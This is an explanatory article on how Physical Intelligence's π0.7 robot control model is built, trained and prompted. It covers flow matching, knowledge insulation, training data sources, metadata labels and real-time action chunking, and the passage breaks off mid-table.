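# How the robot model π0.7 was trained and how it is prompted

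## What is π0.7, and what problem was it built to solve?

π0.7 is a general-purpose robot control model: one neural network that takes in camera images and a prompt and puts out movements for a robot's arms and grippers. Physical Intelligence introduced it on 16 April 2026. Former Google DeepMind researchers and academics from Stanford and Berkeley founded the company in 2024, according to Dina (2026), in *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet*.

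The same π0.7 network makes espresso, folds laundry, builds cardboard boxes and peels vegetables, with no extra training for any of these tasks. Physical Intelligence's announcement, *π0.7* (2026), also shows it loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task for which nobody had collected demonstrations. In the technical paper, *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) report rough success rates, often above 90% on tasks in the training data and between 60 and 80% on new tasks or new pairings of task and robot.

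### From camera image to arm movement

In one task, a two-armed robot peels vegetables over a cutting board, with one camera facing the scene and one on each wrist. The model receives the images, the current joint positions and a prompt. Ai and colleagues print a sample prompt in which the task is to peel vegetables and the next step is to pick up the peeler. The prompt also specifies an attempt lasting 8,000 time steps (two minutes and forty seconds at 50 steps a second), with a quality of 5 out of 5 and no mistakes, and commands in the form of joint positions.

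The model uses this to compute the next 50 target positions for every joint, covering one second of movement. The computation takes 38 milliseconds on a single Nvidia H100 processor in the simplest set-up, and up to 127 milliseconds when the model also processes past images and pictures of the goal. A simple controller turns each target into motor effort, pushing harder the further a joint is from its target and damping the motion to prevent overshoot.

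The robot carries out only the first 15 or 25 of the 50 steps before switching to a new prediction. So if the peeler slips in the gripper, the next images show the slip and the model can correct for it within about half a second. The model computes each new stretch of movement while the arms are still finishing the old one, so they don't have to pause. Once the gripper holds the peeler, the prompt changes to the next step of the task and the loop continues.

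### How such a model learns

Roboticists call this kind of network a vision-language-action model, or VLA. Google coined the term in 2023 for its model RT-2. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) recounts that model's history. Google's team started with a vision-language model, which had already learned from images and text on the web, and trained it to output numbers representing gripper positions. The training examples came from workers who, over 17 months, drove 13 robots by remote control (teleoperation) through more than 130,000 attempts at tasks such as opening drawers and picking things up.

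In one test, web training enabled RT-2 to move a Coke can to a photograph of Taylor Swift, although she appeared nowhere in the robot data. Robotics badly needs such knowledge from the web. Physical Intelligence's *π0* (2024) notes that there is no collection of robot movements comparable to the web's store of text.

Learning from teleoperated recordings is a form of imitation. Every moment of a demonstration pairs what the cameras and joint sensors registered with what the person made the robot do next. Training presents the first half of the pair and adjusts the network until the second half becomes a likely output. For π0.7, Ai and colleagues write the goal as

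$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \pi_{\theta}\left(a_{t:t+H}\mid o_{t-T:t},\, C_t\right)\right]$$

- $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable weights, and $\max_\theta$ for the search for the best ones.
- $\mathcal{D}$ is the training dataset, and $\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}$ an average over examples from it.
- $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, the model that chooses movements. The whole term $\pi_\theta(\dots\mid\dots)$ is the probability it gives to the movement on its left, given the information on its right.
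- $a_{t:t+H}$ is the action chunk: the recorded commands from time $t$ over the next $H$ steps, 50 in π0.7.
- $o_{t-T:t}$ is what the robot's sensors registered over a recent window of length $T$, meaning camera images and joint positions.
- $C_t$ is the context, or prompt.

The logarithm heavily penalizes the model for giving a recorded movement almost no probability. Predicting commands in chunks lets a large network control a robot that takes 50 commands a second, because the network doesn't have to run again for each one.

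This formula has no term for success, so the model learns to imitate a fumbled grasp as much as a clean one, unless something in $o$ or $C$ tells them apart. Black, Brown and colleagues trained the earlier model *π0.5* on the same expression, with a plain language instruction in place of $C_t$. Most of what is new in π0.7 is in what $C_t$ contains.

### The action expert and flow matching

A language model picks each word from a fixed list, but a robot's joint positions vary continuously. In *π0*, Black, Brown and colleagues (2024) therefore gave the company's first model a second set of weights, the action expert, which produces only movements. The action expert takes as input the internal activity of the large vision-language network, usually called the backbone. The action expert grew from 300 million parameters in π0 to 860 million in π0.7, and the backbone grew from 3 billion to 4 billion.

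The expert uses flow matching, a relative of the diffusion method behind many image generators. During training, the software mixes a recorded chunk $A$ with random noise $\epsilon$ of the same size to get $\tau A + (1-\tau)\epsilon$, where $\tau$ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the recorded movement). From this mixture, the expert learns to output the direction that leads from the noise to the recording. At run time, it starts from fresh noise and takes a few short steps, recomputing the direction at each one. π0.7 takes five steps, down from ten in π0.

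For a single joint, if the recorded position is 0.8 and the noise is −0.4, the direction is +1.2, and five steps of 0.24 cover the distance. Real scenes often allow several good movements, such as a grasp from the left or one from the right. Different draws of noise can lead to different grasps, whereas a network trained to give one best guess would tend to reach for a point between them. Flow matching departs slightly from the formula above because the exact log-probability has no convenient form, so it raises an approximate lower bound instead.

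### Keeping the expert's errors out of the backbone

The action expert begins with random weights, while the backbone has already learned from web images and text. Training adjusts both by passing gradients, which indicate how each weight should change, backwards from the output. Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*, found that gradients from the untrained expert harm the backbone. In one of their examples, π0 was told to put a spoon in a bin but grasped a piece of trash instead. It also needed 7.5 times as many training steps as their own model to reach similar performance at clearing a table. Freezing the backbone would protect it, but this approach scored 0%, because web images and text alone do not prepare a network to control a robot.

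Their remedy, knowledge insulation, lets the expert read from the backbone but stops the expert's gradients from reaching it. The backbone still learns about movement, but by predicting discrete action tokens one after another, as a language model predicts words. A tokenizer called FAST makes these tokens. It rewrites each joint's path over the chunk as a sum of slow and fast waves (a discrete cosine transform), rounds the strength of each wave, and merges common number patterns into single tokens (byte-pair encoding). Without this compression, at one token per command value, 50 steps on a robot with 14 values per step would take 700 tokens.

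The tokens are used only in training. π0-FAST, an earlier model that used them to control the robot, took about 750 milliseconds to produce one second of movement. The expert has no access to the tokens during training, so it cannot copy its answer from them.

How much insulation helps depends on the test. When the robot had to put household items into drawers in unfamiliar rooms, every rival design did much worse than the insulated model. On DROID, a public robot benchmark, the insulated model scored 0.55 and π0 scored 0.49, a gap smaller than the margin of 0.09 on each score. Driess and colleagues also found that mixing web images and text into the training could restore good instruction following without the gradient block. Even their best model sometimes ignored instructions, which they think is probably because the scene alone so often predicts what the robot did in the recordings. π0.7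 uses essentially the same insulation recipe, and its richer prompts have to overcome this tendency to ignore instructions, among other things.

### From π0 to π0.7

π0, of October 2024, joined the flow-matching expert to a vision-language model and trained it on about 10,000 hours of robot data. π0.5 followed in April 2025. It learned from a wider mix of sources and named its own next step before moving, and it could clean kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had never been trained on. π0.6, of November 2025, was mostly an enlargement: OpenTau, a software library that reimplements it, lists a bigger backbone, a bigger expert and sharper input images. A sister model from the same month, π∗0.6, added practice. As *π∗0.6* (2025) sets out, its developers used reinforcement learning, which improves a policy from the results of its own attempts, and gave the model an extra input marking whether an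 action was better or worse than expected. π0.7 builds on π0.6, adds a memory for recent images that the company had published in March 2026, and greatly expands the prompt.

### Why more data could make a robot worse

According to Ai and colleagues, π0, π0.5 and π0.6 received a short description of the task as their context. A phrase like "fold the t-shirt" leaves nearly every detail of the folding unspecified. One operator might lay the shirt flat and fold the sleeves first, another might start from the hem, and a third might drop the shirt twice and finish late. A model given only the phrase as context then has three conflicting examples of how to do the same task.

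Yet there are good reasons to want all three recordings. Black and colleagues had already argued, when they built π0, that a model trained only on polished demonstrations never learns to recover from mistakes, since such demonstrations hardly contain any. They therefore trained in two phases, first on everything and then on a small, carefully chosen set for the task at hand, which ranged from 5 hours of recordings for the simplest tasks to 100 or more for the hardest. This works, but each demanding task needs its own data and its own specialist version of the model. Filtering the recordings beforehand takes a similar amount of work and discards whatever the model could have learned from the rejected ones.

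Simply merging all the data also fails. Ai and colleagues describe the result as a model that "averages together different modes in the dataset". A flow-matching model can keep several distinct movements separate, so this description is a little too strong if taken literally. But without a way to favor the better movements, the model would still produce clumsy ones roughly as often as they appear in the data, and it might switch methods halfway through a fold.

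π0.7 is trained with prompts that describe both the task and how the robot did it, using step-by-step language, labels for speed, quality and mistakes, and pictures of the intended result. The training data can therefore include both good and bad recordings, and at run time the prompt specifies good performance.

π∗0.6 used an earlier version of this idea, a better-or-worse marker. π0.7 extends that kind of labelling to a single model for many tasks, and to data that includes other robots and videos of people.

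### What outsiders can use

Physical Intelligence has published the weights of π0 and π0.5 in the openpi code repository, where developers can download and adapt them for their own robots. It did not publish the weights of π0.7, but its April announcement included an email address for prospective partners.

Another route opened on 13 October 2026, when Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announced the beta version of an API, a service that other firms' software can call over the internet. Access is through a waitlist. Developers upload their own recordings, fine-tune a model on the company's computers and run it from there. After four days of work with the service, Almond, a maker of two-armed robots, had its machine smoothing the edges of parts for its own assembly. Some early users had trouble with their network connections, which is a constraint when a robot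 is waiting for its next chunk from a model in a distant data centre.

It is less clear whether those users are running π0.7. Physical Intelligence describes the offer as "our latest models", but its introduction to the offer names only π0 and π0.5. π0.7 was the most recent model the company had announced by name, so it is the most likely candidate. However, the company says it can change the models behind the API rapidly, so customers may already be using a newer model that it hasn't named.

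## What data was π0.7 trained on?

π0.7 learned from recordings of robots, first-person videos of people, and images and text from the web. Only the robot recordings are sure to contain what the model has to produce, which is commands for a robot's joints and grippers. Many of them are demonstrations. The rest are attempts by earlier models, corrections that people made during those attempts, and datasets that other laboratories have published.

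Ai and colleagues kept failed and clumsy robot episodes in π0.7's training data, along with the successful ones. For the last stage of training the company's earlier model, π0.5, Black and colleagues had kept only episodes that succeeded and stayed under a set length.

### Demonstrations

Demonstrations pair camera images and joint positions with an operator's commands, and they are the most direct data on how a particular robot does a particular task. Mobile robots have a rear camera as well as the usual front and wrist cameras.

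Operators controlled static and mobile robots, with one or two arms, in laboratories, mock homes and real homes. Ai and colleagues do not give the number of homes, but the earlier work on π0.5 gives some idea of how such data is collected. For that model, Black and colleagues used about 400 hours of data from mobile robots in about 100 homes. They also took fixed arms into a wider range of homes, because these are lighter and easier to move. Laboratory recordings added more types of robots and tasks, from folding shirts to grinding coffee beans.

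Much of π0.7's data comes from light, six-jointed arms like those on the company's static two-armed robot. The two-armed UR5e, which has heavy industrial arms, is among the robots with the least data. Its weight makes it hard to steer by remote control, and it takes only 20 commands a second instead of the usual 50.

### Earlier models' attempts, and people's corrections

A rollout contains the same kinds of data as a demonstration, including images, joint positions and commands, but a model chose the commands. Physical Intelligence saved episodes from its model evaluations for training. It also used the attempts that π∗0.6 made during reinforcement learning. Some of these attempts are very good, so π0.7 can learn a specialist's skill by imitating them. When Ai and colleagues trained a version without rollouts, it did worse on every task in that comparison.

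The failures are also useful because rollouts are full of the situations that follow small errors, which polished demonstrations hardly contain. Physical Intelligence has explained that robots trained only by imitation often fail because a small error, such as a gripper in slightly the wrong spot, leads to a situation a little unlike those in the training data, where a bigger error is more likely.

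However, a failed rollout doesn't show how to recover, so the training data also includes human interventions. A person watching a rollout takes control when the robot gets into trouble. The recording then contains both the kind of situation a model's actions lead to and the commands a human used to deal with it.

Ai and colleagues excluded from the training data all rollouts from tasks meant to test generalization, including those in their paper. If the training data had included the robot's earlier attempts at loading an air fryer, its later success at that task would be weak evidence that it can do new tasks. The rule applies only to autonomous episodes. Ordinary demonstrations could still contain related actions, and the company later found two in which a robot closes an air fryer.

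### Open robot datasets

The technical paper lists open robot datasets among the training data but doesn't name them. The company's announcement names one, DROID, which was recorded on a single-armed robot called the Franka.

More is known about the open data used to train π0. Black and colleagues drew 9.1% of its training mixture from DROID, Bridge v2 and Open X-Embodiment, which pools data from 22 robots. The robots in these datasets usually have one or two cameras and take between 2 and 10 commands a second, which is slow for delicate work. But the datasets cover a wide range of objects and places, so they mostly add breadth to a company's own recordings of hard tasks.

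### Web data

The web examples contain no robot actions. In some, the backbone gets an image and has to locate an object, name one of its attributes or answer a question about the scene. Others are plain text or videos that need a caption. Some of these videos are the company's own robot recordings, so the model can learn both movement and description from the same footage.

For π0.5, Black and colleagues took captions from the public datasets COCO and CapsFusion, and questions from VQAv2, Cambrian-7M and PixMo. They added web images of indoor scenes with boxes drawn around household objects. Ai and colleagues don't name the corresponding datasets for π0.7.

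As with RT-2, this material helps the model connect words to things, for example when a test instruction is to pick up the object used for eating soup. The robot cannot learn from it how to grip the spoon by its handle.

### How video of people can teach a robot

First-person, or egocentric, video falls between web data and robot data. It shows hands doing real tasks in places where taking a robot would be expensive, but it contains no joint commands. One remedy is to estimate the path of the hands and treat it as the path of a robot's grippers.

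Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues tested this remedy on π0.5 in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025). They recorded 14 hours of people repeating four tasks with a camera on the head and one on each wrist. Software reconstructed the movement of the head and the positions of 17 points on each hand. It used the palm, middle finger and ring finger to compute the hand's position and orientation, which stood in for those of a robot's gripper. How far a hand is open is hard to estimate while it holds something, so the model learned to open and close its gripper from robot data only. People also labelled the steps in the videos, and the model learned to predict the next step as well as the movement.

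The researchers then fine-tuned π0.5 on an equal mix of these videos and robot recordings of the most similar task. Every test situation included something that appeared only in the videos.

| Task | What only the videos showed | Robot data alone | With human video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a spice rack | The test kitchen | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser | The test bedroom | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing a table | New objects, such as kitchen tools | 53% | 63% |
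| Sorting eggs | The rule of sorting by color | 57% | 78% |

The figures for the spice rack and dresser are success rates. For the table task, they are the share of objects put in the right place, and for the eggs, the share sorted correctly. Each result comes from 20 to 40 trials, so the largest gain is reliable but the smaller ones are less certain. Without the videos of people, the robot could pack eggs into cartons but sorted them more or less at random. It learned the sorting rule from the videos.

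This worked only because π0.5 had already trained on many robots and scenes. Kareer and colleagues repeated the experiment with models that had no earlier robot training, or had trained on only a quarter of the full variety of scenes and tasks, and the videos did not help. On the dresser task, the videos still did not help at half the variety, and may have hurt performance. They clearly helped at three quarters and above, and adding data from other kinds of robot increased the gains further.

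The researchers' explanation is that varied training leads the network to represent a human hand and a robot gripper in similar ways. When they plotted the network's internal activity, human and robot scenes formed separate clusters after little robot training and overlapped after a lot. The overlap grew along with the benefit, which fits the explanation but does not show that one caused the other.

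The model learned both what to do next and how to move from the videos. On the spice rack task, the researchers first used the human data to train only the part that names the next step. The part that moves the arms then followed "pick up the spice bottle" incorrectly, reaching for bottles already on the tray. When they used the human data to train only the movement part, the part that names the next step kept giving the instruction to pick up a bottle long after the robot had done so.

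For the eggs and the dresser, human video was nearly as useful as a similar amount of data from the robot being tested, but for clearing the table it was clearly worse. Kareer and colleagues also collected 7.45 hours of table clearing on a different robot. Like the human video, these recordings beat the baseline but fell short of data from the robot being tested, so human video acts like data from one more embodiment in the training mixture.

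The experiment was small, and the videos were close to ideal. The people wore cameras, repeated set tasks, kept their hands in view and sometimes worked in the room where the robot would be tested. *EgoStudy* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) was a larger study that used about 1,850 hours of human video from many sources. It held the robot data fixed at about 350 hours and increased the share of human video used from 1% to 100%. For a VLA, the error in predicting how a real robot's wrist would travel fell by 20.2%, but the errors for wrist rotation and for the fingers did not fall consistently.

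Success in a simulated kitchen rose from 38.3% to 43.8% (92 to 105 of 240 trials), a difference that could be due to chance. A second type of model, which also predicts future video, improved by a similar amount, so the gain may well be real, but it is small for a hundredfold increase in human data. The weak result for fingers should matter less for π0.7, because its robots all have two-jawed grippers.

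Ai and colleagues don't specify whether the human video used to train π0.7 included hand positions, as the video in Kareer and colleagues' study did. Video without hand positions can still teach the order of steps in a task. The human video also helps train the separate image generator that produces π0.7's subgoal images.

### Who wrote the labels

People did most of the labelling. They divided recordings into segments and described each in text. One label from an air fryer episode is "push the frying basket into the airfryer". For π0, such segments typically lasted about two seconds. People also scored the quality of episodes from 1 to 5 and coarsely marked the segments where the robot made a mistake, such as missing a grasp or doing the wrong step.

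Labeling an episode's length requires no judgment, because software counts the time steps and rounds to the nearest 500. Anything from 1,750 to 2,250 steps becomes 2,000. That is 40 seconds on most of the robots but 100 seconds on the UR5e, which takes fewer steps per second.

Writing text for every segment is expensive, but some evidence suggests that the detail helps. When Yuan and colleagues replaced full captions with just a verb and an object, their models predicted robot movements less accurately. Leaving recordings uncut, instead of dividing them into complete actions, also hurt performance. Those tests used other models, but the reason should also apply to π0.7: a label that is vague or covers the wrong stretch of time fits too many different movements.

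Very large datasets take too long for people to label by hand. For *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), the Chinese company Xiaomi collected more than 100,000 hours of recordings, cut them into pieces of equal length and had a vision-language model describe what changed in each piece. The whole job took about two weeks. The descriptions weren't worded like the instructions people give robots, so Xiaomi then trained its model on a smaller set with ordinary instructions, including more than 1,000 hours that people had divided and labelled by hand.

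### How much data there was

Ai and colleagues do not publish the total hours of data used to train π0.7, the share that came from each source, or the sampling weights, which set how often training draws on each source. Other developers have disclosed more about their data, but they measure it in different units.

| Model | Published size of the movement data |
|---|---|
| π0 (October 2024) | About 10,000 hours from the company's own robots, plus open datasets |
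| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 (February 2026) | About 200 million time steps |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 (July 2026) | Over 100,000 hours from hand-held grippers, then about 10,000 hours, mostly from robots |
| π0.7 (April 2026) | Not published |

How many hours a count of time steps represents depends on the number of steps per second. Black and colleagues counted 903 million steps in π0's own recordings, 797 million of them from two-armed robots. The full 903 million would take about 5,000 hours at 50 steps a second and about 12,500 hours at 20. *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026) reports 200 million steps, less than a quarter of π0's count, but its model also trained on more than 80 million examples of images with text.

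The 100,000 hours should also be read with care, because they were recorded without robots. People used handheld grippers that track their own movement, a method called the Universal Manipulation Interface. It records the gripper opening and closing, which video of bare hands lacks, and it costs less than remote control, but the model still has to learn to drive an actual arm. Xiaomi recorded a little over 7,200 hours on its own robots, less than π0 had in 2024.

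The amount of data did matter for Xiaomi's model. In a trial with part of the collection, the model overfit when trained on 2,500 or 5,000 hours, and its errors on unseen recordings fell at first and then rose. With 10,000 or 20,000 hours, the errors kept falling.

Sampling weights can change the mix of data a model trains on as much as the sizes of the datasets do. Black and colleagues weighted each pairing of task and robot in π0 by $n^{0.43}$, where $n$ is its number of samples. A pairing with 100 times as many samples as another therefore got only about 7 times the weight ($100^{0.43} \approx 7.2$), which kept laundry folding from dominating the training data. In the second stage of training its model, Xiaomi drew 85% of examples from its own robots and 5% each from open robot datasets, hand-held grippers and image-and-text data.

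Nobody outside the company can tell whether rollouts make up 5% or 50% of π0.7's training examples. This makes the training hard to reproduce. It also makes it hard to judge how much of the improvement over π0.6 came from more data, except where the paper directly compares versions of π0.7.

One indirect clue to the scale of the effort is the number of operators. For a comparison with the robot, Ai and colleagues recruited ten operators from the most experienced 2% at the company. If that percentage is exact, the company has had at least 500 operators. The ten averaged 375 hours each at the controls, but we can't calculate the total hours of training data from this because the other operators had less experience and not every hour of practice becomes training data.

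Some websites give totals anyway. Claru's *π₀.₇ Foundation Model*, a blog post from a company that sells robot training data, cites the technical paper for "over 10,000 hours" of data and a model of 7 billion parameters. The paper gives no number of hours and puts the model at about 5 billion parameters. The hours figure may come from the π0 paper, which uses the same phrase. Live in the Future estimates roughly 10 million episodes by assuming that Physical Intelligence has ten times as much data as Open X-Embodiment, but notes that the company has not disclosed the real number.

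## What does a prompt contain, and how does the model read it?

The vegetable-peeling prompt that Ai and colleagues print as a sample begins with pictures, followed by six short text fields.

| Part | Value in the sample | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Subgoal images | Up to three pictures | The scene a few seconds ahead, or at the end of the current step |
| Task | Peel vegetables | The whole job |
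| Subtask | Pick up the peeler | The current step |
| Speed | 8000 | The length of the whole episode, in time steps |
| Quality | 5 | The whole episode, on a scale of 1 to 5 |
| Mistake | False | The current segment |
| Control mode | Joint | The format of the model's commands |

The task stays the same throughout, so it doesn't specify whether the robot should now reach for the peeler or scrape peelings into the trash. The subtask specifies the current step and changes whenever the robot moves on to another. At run time, a person or a second model writes the subtask. The task still matters because it can affect how the robot should carry out a step. For example, a robot that picks up a peeler to use it needs a firm grip on the handle, while one that is tidying up can hold it almost anywhere.

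Text leaves out a lot about movement. "Open the fridge door", for example, doesn't specify how to grasp the handle. A subgoal image for a wrist camera shows the grip, and one for the front camera shows where the objects should end up. Subgoal images can also show what is hard to describe, such as how a neatly folded T-shirt looks. A separate image generator produces these images while the robot works.

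The metadata labels describe how the work was done, because a picture of a peeled cucumber looks the same whether the peeling took two minutes or six. The speed label records the length of the episode, so a higher number means a slower robot. The quality label distinguishes an episode that was slow because the operator was careful from one that was slow because the operator kept dropping things. Both labels describe whole episodes, but a good episode can include a missed grasp, so the mistake label marks the segment where that happened.

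The control mode specifies what the output numbers mean. In joint mode, they are target positions for the joints. In end-effector mode, they are a target position and orientation for the hand, and software then uses inverse kinematics to calculate joint positions that would put the hand there. The training data contains both formats, so without the label the network could use the wrong one.

The format seems to matter little for performance. Ai and colleagues compared the two formats on π0.5 and π0.6, using six tasks that required transferring a skill to another robot, and the plotted scores don't differ substantially. They tested π0.7 on this kind of transfer in joint mode only.

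The sample has no field for the type of robot or for how many commands it takes per second, so the network has to infer both from the images and joint readings.

### Why training leaves parts of the prompt out

During training, Ai and colleagues randomly drop parts of the prompt and some of the camera images. If every training example had a complete prompt, a user's prompt with one field missing would be unlike any the model had trained on.

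| Part | How often training leaves it out |
|---|---|
| Subgoal images | 75% of examples |
| Subtask | 30% of the examples that have subgoal images |
| All metadata labels together | 15% |
| Each metadata label on its own | A further 5% |
| Past camera frames | 30% |
| Rear camera image | 30%, on robots that have one |
| Control mode | Never |

If these random choices are independent, 7.5% of examples have a subgoal image but no subtask ($0.25 \times 0.30$), and about 73% have all three metadata labels ($0.85 \times 0.95^3$). Only about 13% have a prompt as complete as the printed sample, with subgoal images, a subtask and every label ($0.25 \times 0.70 \times 0.73$). Another 11% have neither subgoal images nor metadata ($0.75 \times 0.15$), and their prompts look much like the plain-language prompts of π0.5. In a large dataset, even these small shares give the network many examples of each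 combination.

Leaving out a field is not the same as asking for good work, however. Suppose the quality score $q$ is missing, and $C$ is the rest of the prompt. Because the omission is random, training pushes the network towards a mixture:

$$\pi(a \mid o, C) = \sum_{q=1}^{5} p(q \mid o, C)\;\pi(a \mid o, C, q)$$

Here $a$ is the movement, $o$ is the sensor reading, and $p(q \mid o, C)$ is the share of recordings with score $q$ among those that match the current scene and the rest of the prompt. If 40% of the matching recordings scored 5 and 60% scored 2, a prompt with no quality score should lead to clumsy peeling about 60% of the time. At run time, Ai and colleagues always supply the metadata and control mode, but the subtask and pictures are optional.

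Ai and colleagues added subgoal images to only a quarter of the examples because they found that the model trained much faster with them. Given an image of the present and one of a few seconds later, the network only has to work out which movement connects them, a problem that roboticists call inverse dynamics. They were probably concerned that a network that always had subgoal images would get too little practice at acting on text. They also dropped the subtask from some of the examples with subgoal images, because an image often contains the same information in more detail.

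Random omission also makes classifier-free guidance possible. This technique strengthens a label's effect by comparing the model's outputs with and without the label, so the model must be able to handle both kinds of prompt.

### How 27 images become seven

The backbone of π0.7 started as Gemma 3, a vision-language model from Google. About 400 million of its 4 billion parameters are in the vision encoder, which turns images into tokens, the units that the rest of the network processes.

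A robot can have up to four cameras, and each supplies its current frame and up to five earlier ones, spaced a second apart. The prompt can also include up to three subgoal images, one for each camera except the rear one. That makes up to 27 images, each 448 by 448 pixels. If the backbone had to process all of them in full, the robot would wait too long for its next movement.

Ai and colleagues avoid this with a video encoder from the company's earlier work on memory, which Torne, Pertsch and colleagues (2026) describe in *MEM*. The encoder cuts every frame into small patches. In most of its layers, a patch exchanges information only with other patches in the same frame. In every fourth layer, it also takes in information from the same patch in earlier frames. The upper layers then discard the patches from earlier frames, so any useful information from them must already be in the current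 frame's patches. The backbone receives as many tokens as it would for a single frame per camera, which in π0.7 reduces 27 images to the equivalent of seven.

For $K$ frames of $n$ patches each, comparing every pair of patches takes on the order of $n^2K^2$ operations. Handling space and time separately reduces this to $Kn^2 + nK^2$. With 1,000 patches and six frames, that is about 6 million comparisons instead of 36 million. The design adds no weights, and with a single frame it starts out identical to the original encoder, so it retains what Gemma 3 had learned about images.

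Five seconds of memory is enough to keep track of an object hidden behind the robot's own arm, or to try a different grip after a failed grasp. After the main training, Torne and colleagues could extend the window to up to 18 frames, covering 54 seconds. For anything older, their system relies on a short written summary of what the robot has done so far.

π0.7 converts each set of joint readings into a single token. π0.6 wrote the readings out as text, which would take many tokens for six sets.

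### Which tokens can draw on which

The network uses attention, which updates each token with information from other tokens. A mask determines which other tokens that information can come from.

In the main text of their paper, Ai and colleagues put the camera images first, then the subgoal images and the text. Each camera token can draw on all the others, whether they come earlier or later. Subgoal tokens draw on each other and on the camera images. A text token draws only on what comes before it, as in an ordinary language model. The action expert handles a chunk as 50 tokens, one per step. These draw on the backbone's processing of the images and text and on each other, so later steps in a movement can influence earlier ones.

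An appendix to the same paper conflicts with the main text on two points. It places the subgoal images "after the text prompt". For prompts without subgoal images, it refers to the pattern of π0.5, in which Black and colleagues let images, text and joint readings all draw on each other, so the text tokens would no longer be limited to what comes before them. The copy of the paper on the company's website has the same wording, so the mismatch is not a conversion error.

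The network can interpret whichever comes second, the pictures or the text, in light of what came first. The printed sample has the pictures first, which fits the main text, so the network can use the picture to interpret the words "pick up the peeler". The action expert has access to both in either case, so the order probably has little effect on the robot, but anyone who wants to rebuild the model would have to try both orders.

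### From steps to seconds

π0.7 counts time in steps, and the same number of steps lasts longer on the UR5e than on the company's other robots.

| | At 50 steps a second | At 20 steps a second (UR5e) |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 20 milliseconds | 50 milliseconds |
| A full chunk of 50 steps | 1 second | 2.5 seconds |
| 15 or 25 steps, after which a new prediction starts | 0.3 or 0.5 seconds | 0.75 or 1.25 seconds |
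| 12 steps, the longest delay in training | 240 milliseconds | 600 milliseconds |

With the same settings, the UR5e can go more than a second before the model uses new images, so it is slower to correct a slip.

### Computing the next chunk while the old one runs

The network takes 38 to 127 milliseconds to compute a chunk, so at 50 steps a second the robot executes roughly two to six steps before the new chunk is ready.

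It could stop and wait, but the pauses slow the work and make the arms move in a way that the training data doesn't contain. It could also carry on with the old chunk and switch to the new one as soon as it arrives. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) gives the example of an arm that is about to pass over an obstacle when a new chunk arrives with a path underneath it. A sudden switch jerks the arm, and averaging the two paths could send it into the obstacle.

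The solution, real-time chunking, resembles the way image software fills in a missing part of a photograph. While the network computes a new chunk, the robot will carry out the next few steps of the old one. The new chunk therefore has to begin with exactly those steps, and the network fills in the rest to match.

Suppose π0.7 starts a new prediction every 25 steps and each one takes six steps to compute. The calculation begins when the robot has finished step 25 of the old chunk. The robot carries out steps 26 to 31 in the meantime. These six steps are also the first six of the new chunk, so the robot can move over at the seventh without a jolt. The old chunk must have enough steps left to cover the wait, or

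$$d \le H - s$$

where $d$ is the delay, $H$ is the length of the chunk and $s$ is the number of steps between predictions. With $H = 50$ and $s = 25$, there are 25 steps to spare, about twice the longest delay that π0.7 trained on.

The first version of this method forced the two chunks to match at run time, through extra calculations at every stage of turning noise into movement. π0.7 uses a version that needs less computation. *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking* (Black, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes this version, which builds the matching into training. The software takes a recorded chunk, picks a delay at random and leaves that many opening steps free of noise. It adds noise to the remaining steps and scores the network only on those. The network learns to continue smoothly from opening steps it cannot change.

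In tests on π0.6, the total delay, including the connection to a remote processor, averaged 108 milliseconds with the new version and 135 with the old. In a simulated benchmark with 2,048 trials per setting, the new version solved more tasks at delays of two steps or more, and very slightly fewer at shorter delays. On real robots that made espresso and built boxes, the two versions had similar success rates and speeds, so the new version's main advantage was that it needed less computation. Both were faster than having the robot stop to wait.

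For π0.7, Ai and colleagues simulated delays of 0 to 12 steps during training. At 50 steps a second, 12 steps last 240 milliseconds, which leaves at least 113 milliseconds beyond the network's own computing time for other delays, such as a slow connection between the robot and a distant data centre. The model was not trained on longer delays.

The training-time version is also less flexible because it ties the new chunk to the old one only for the length of the delay. The original also gave some weight to the old chunk's later steps, which helps keep the robot from changing its plan halfway through a movement. *Action-Prior Denoising for Smooth Real-Time Chunking* (2026) proposes a compromise in which loosely constrained steps follow the fixed ones.

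The models that write subtasks and draw subgoal images run separately, and π0.7 doesn't wait for them. It generates each new chunk using the most recent text and images available, so for a moment after the robot finishes a step, the prompt can still describe that step.

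## How do labels for speed, quality and mistakes make poor recordings useful?

We can use an invented example to work out what a model learns from mixed data. Operators have made 100 recordings of a robot picking up a cup. In 70 of them, the gripper takes the handle, a grasp that holds 95% of the time. In the other 30, it pinches the rim, and the cup slips half the time. For simplicity, we represent the gripper's target as a point on a line, with the handle at +1 and the rim at −1.

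A network that gives one best guess would output the average of the two grasps, $0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times (-1) = 0.4$, and miss both. A flow-matching model can represent both. Its first step moves towards the average, because pure noise doesn't show which recording it belongs with. As the noise clears, the half-formed movement gets closer to one grasp than the other, and the later steps move towards that grasp.

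With π0.7's five denoising steps, a perfectly trained network and standard Gaussian noise, about 71% of draws end at the handle, 26% at the rim and 3% somewhere between. If the in-between grasps always fail, the robot holds the cup in about 80% of attempts. Most failures therefore come from clumsy rim grasps that the model reproduces accurately, and only a few from blends of the two grasps.

Now suppose people score the recordings, and 57 of the handle grasps and 3 of the rim grasps get a 5. A model trained with the score in its prompt learns that 57 of the 60 grasps scored 5 were by the handle. When prompted with a 5, it takes the handle about 95% of the time and holds the cup in about 93% of attempts. In a long task with ten such grasps, the chance of getting through all of them without a slip rises from about 11% to 47%.

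Deleting every recording that scored below 5 would work just as well in this example, but it would discard whatever else the other 40 show, such as how to steady a cup that has begun to tip. A model trained with labels can learn to steady the cup while associating the clumsy grasp with a low score. Experiments are needed to determine whether real models benefit in this way.

### What the labels record and how to set them

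At run time, Ai and colleagues set the three labels of the episode metadata to values that go with fast, clean work.

| Label | Value in training | Value at run time |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Episode length in time steps, in bins of 500 | The 15th percentile of the task's episode lengths |
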